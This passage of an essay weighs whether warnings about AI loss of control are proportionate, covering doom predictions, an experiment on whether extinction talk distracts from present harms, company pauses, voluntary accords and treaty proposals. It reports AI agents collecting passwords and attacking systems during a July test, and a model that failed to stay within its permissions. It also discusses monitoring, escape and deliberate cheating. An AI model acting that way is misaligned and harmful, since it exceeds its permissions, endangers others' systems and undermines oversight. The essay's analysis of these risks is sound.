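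**Earlier predictions of doom.** Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, overpopulation, global warming, or pollution and resource depletion. None has come true so far, but the article concedes that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning. Four predictions are also a very small sample. Even if all four were settled and independent, it would still be plausible that up to about 53 per cent of such predictions come true. Two of them are not settled, because nuclear war and global warming remain dangers.

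Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) warns readers against arguments that assume first that language models will become generally intelligent and then that such AI will kill people. This is sound advice about long chains of reasoning, and it weakens the book's claim of near certainty, but it is a poorer guide to how far AI will advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if it could "magically" obtain billions of dollars of computing power, which companies then bought.

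The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that people who fear AI are projecting human ambition onto machines. He returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which distinguished AI safety from AI doom. The point about ambition doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument doesn't assume that AI has any, though it is a good answer to films about vengeful robots. The July agents, for example, collected passwords because passwords were useful for the test.

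### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that the fantasy of extinction distracts people from damage that AI is already doing. *Nature*'s editors made the same complaint in 2023, and the Breakthrough essay says it distracts them from human misuse of AI. Unlike most claims in this debate, researchers have tested this one directly in an experiment.

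Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published the results in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned people to read different news headlines. Some described AI as a catastrophic threat, some described present problems such as bias and misinformation, and some described benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various risks.

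Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, they were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

The experiments averaged about 3,600 people each, so a large distracting effect would probably have shown up. They are therefore strong evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed supply of worry that warnings about extinction use up. But they measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot show what months of coverage do. They also didn't study legislators, whose time is limited. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and devotes four to superintelligence has six left for everything else. Critics who believe legislators are being distracted should count hearings, laws and research grants before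 and after September 2026, but they have not produced such a count.

The same measures can also address both concerns. After July, OpenAI began requiring closer monitoring of agents and clearer rules on who can stop a test. Both changes would help against an ordinary data breach as well as a future loss of control.

### Do the responses fit the danger?

OpenAI's first pause stopped only one type of training, for models it planned to release, and lasted two weeks. On 26 August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run while it improved isolation and monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures address the faults the inquiry found, and they caused the company some delay. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments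 for several weeks.

The weakness is that each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI paused more work in September and shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #195*, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The newer model may well be safer, but OpenAI made that judgment itself and profits from the release. It has let in outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz describes them as only "somewhat embedded". He reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. That makes strong outside evaluation more important, because staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to report problems.

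#### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The threshold formula partly supports the change. Suppose the expected loss from a disaster is 10 and a pause costs a company 1. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, it might prevent a twentieth of the loss, or 0.5, which is less than the pause costs. If five companies pause together and prevent half the loss, the gain of 5 equals their combined cost, and preventing any more would make the pause worthwhile. A company could therefore reasonably refuse to pause alone but agree to pause with others.

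Still, the old pledge was valuable because it bound the company before it came under commercial pressure. A replacement that depends on the company's own view of its lead is easy to escape, and it gives outsiders less reason to believe Anthropic will make sacrifices to act on its warnings.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what it called "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump later chose Jay Clayton to lead a new federal task force on the subject.

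The accord costs little, so it is worth having even if the danger is small. Better internal controls might have prevented the July attack, because a team at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, but the managers who handled the outage in early July did not know what the signs meant. The accord's effect will depend on whether an auditor can publish findings and stop a release, since one who can only advise the board would prevent a much smaller share of the loss.

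Congress has not settled on anything stronger. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to legislators. Zvi, in *AI #191*, calls it similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. Other people are suing AI companies to make them stop.

#### An international slowdown or ban

Proposals for an international limit differ greatly in strength. Dario Amodei proposed in September that companies accept outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. The United States and China agreed that month to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to further talks. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty requiring international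 monitoring of any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and they want governments to uphold it by force if necessary.

A rough calculation shows that whether a ban is worthwhile depends heavily on disputed figures. Suppose, with invented costs, that a ban would cost the world $1 trillion a year for 20 years and halve the risk of extinction. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the ban is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 20 ÷ (0.5 × 8,000), or 0.5 per cent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate was just below that threshold and the specialists' was well above it, so the two groups would reach opposite conclusions. If secret projects meant that the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 2.5 per cent. It would rise further if nuclear powers used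 force against each other to enforce the ban, because that would add a risk of war.

Mowshowitz advises people to ask whether they would ideally want a pause before asking how to achieve one. This keeps doubts about the remedy separate from doubts about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures on both grounds, but many critics who reject a treaty as unworkable write as if they had shown that the danger is small.

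The Future of Life Institute's statement at least specifies what would end the ban, although "broad scientific agreement" needs a definition. An agreement to limit only the largest training runs for a fixed period would restrict AI development far less than a ban. It would also produce evidence if outside researchers used that time to test whether they could reliably detect disobedient agents. The scientists' pause before Asilomar took this form, but it relied on a few hundred biologists with no product to sell. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, so a limit on them would need inspection.

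### The five tests

| Test | People who warn of losing control | People who call the warning a panic |
|---|---|---|
| Record of similar alarms | Weak: no earlier technology wiped out humanity, though Yudkowsky's early predictions about deceptive AI came true | Weak: they cite a few failed prophecies, and survivors could not have recorded a true one |
| Response to facts | Mixed: many change their estimates, but near certainty leaves little room to | Mixed: Narayanan and Kapoor made checkable predictions; Ball dismisses probabilities |
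| Source of the warning | Company staff with mixed interests, and independent scientists without them | Mostly independent of AI companies, but few have worked on the newest systems |
| Route to harm | Early steps observed, final ones conjectured | They explain July well, but seldom say what would stop a far more capable system |
| Severity against cost | Strong for monitoring, audits and short pauses; uncertain for a ban | Strong against a ban that rivals evade; weak against cheap measures |
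| Verdict | Proportionate concern; near certainty of death is not supported | Right about the certainty, wrong to dismiss the concern |

Some people on both sides respond to evidence. Aaronson became more alarmed as AI improved. Mowshowitz, who is very worried, wrote in October about a new claim that researchers can label what individual parts of a neural network mean. If true, he said, it makes the problem look substantially easier. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor said in their essay that they had tried to make predictions that could test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

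It is proportionate to believe that a loss of control is possible and worth spending money to prevent, but not every response to that belief is proportionate. A reader who cancels plans to have children because an AI researcher quoted a 10 per cent risk is relying on a number that nobody knows how to measure. A government that waits for a disaster before requiring outside checks is assuming that the last steps towards a loss of control are impossible, which nobody has shown.

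Concern should rise if an agent attacked outside systems while all of its developer's normal safeguards were running, or kept operating after its developer tried to shut it down. Either event would give some observational support to the later steps, which are now conjecture. Concern should fall if outside evaluators with full access watched increasingly capable models for a year or more, used tests known to catch deliberate cheating, and found no attempts to escape. A company's own assurance that it found none would be much weaker evidence, since OpenAI's staff saw the signs in May and the attack still happened in July.
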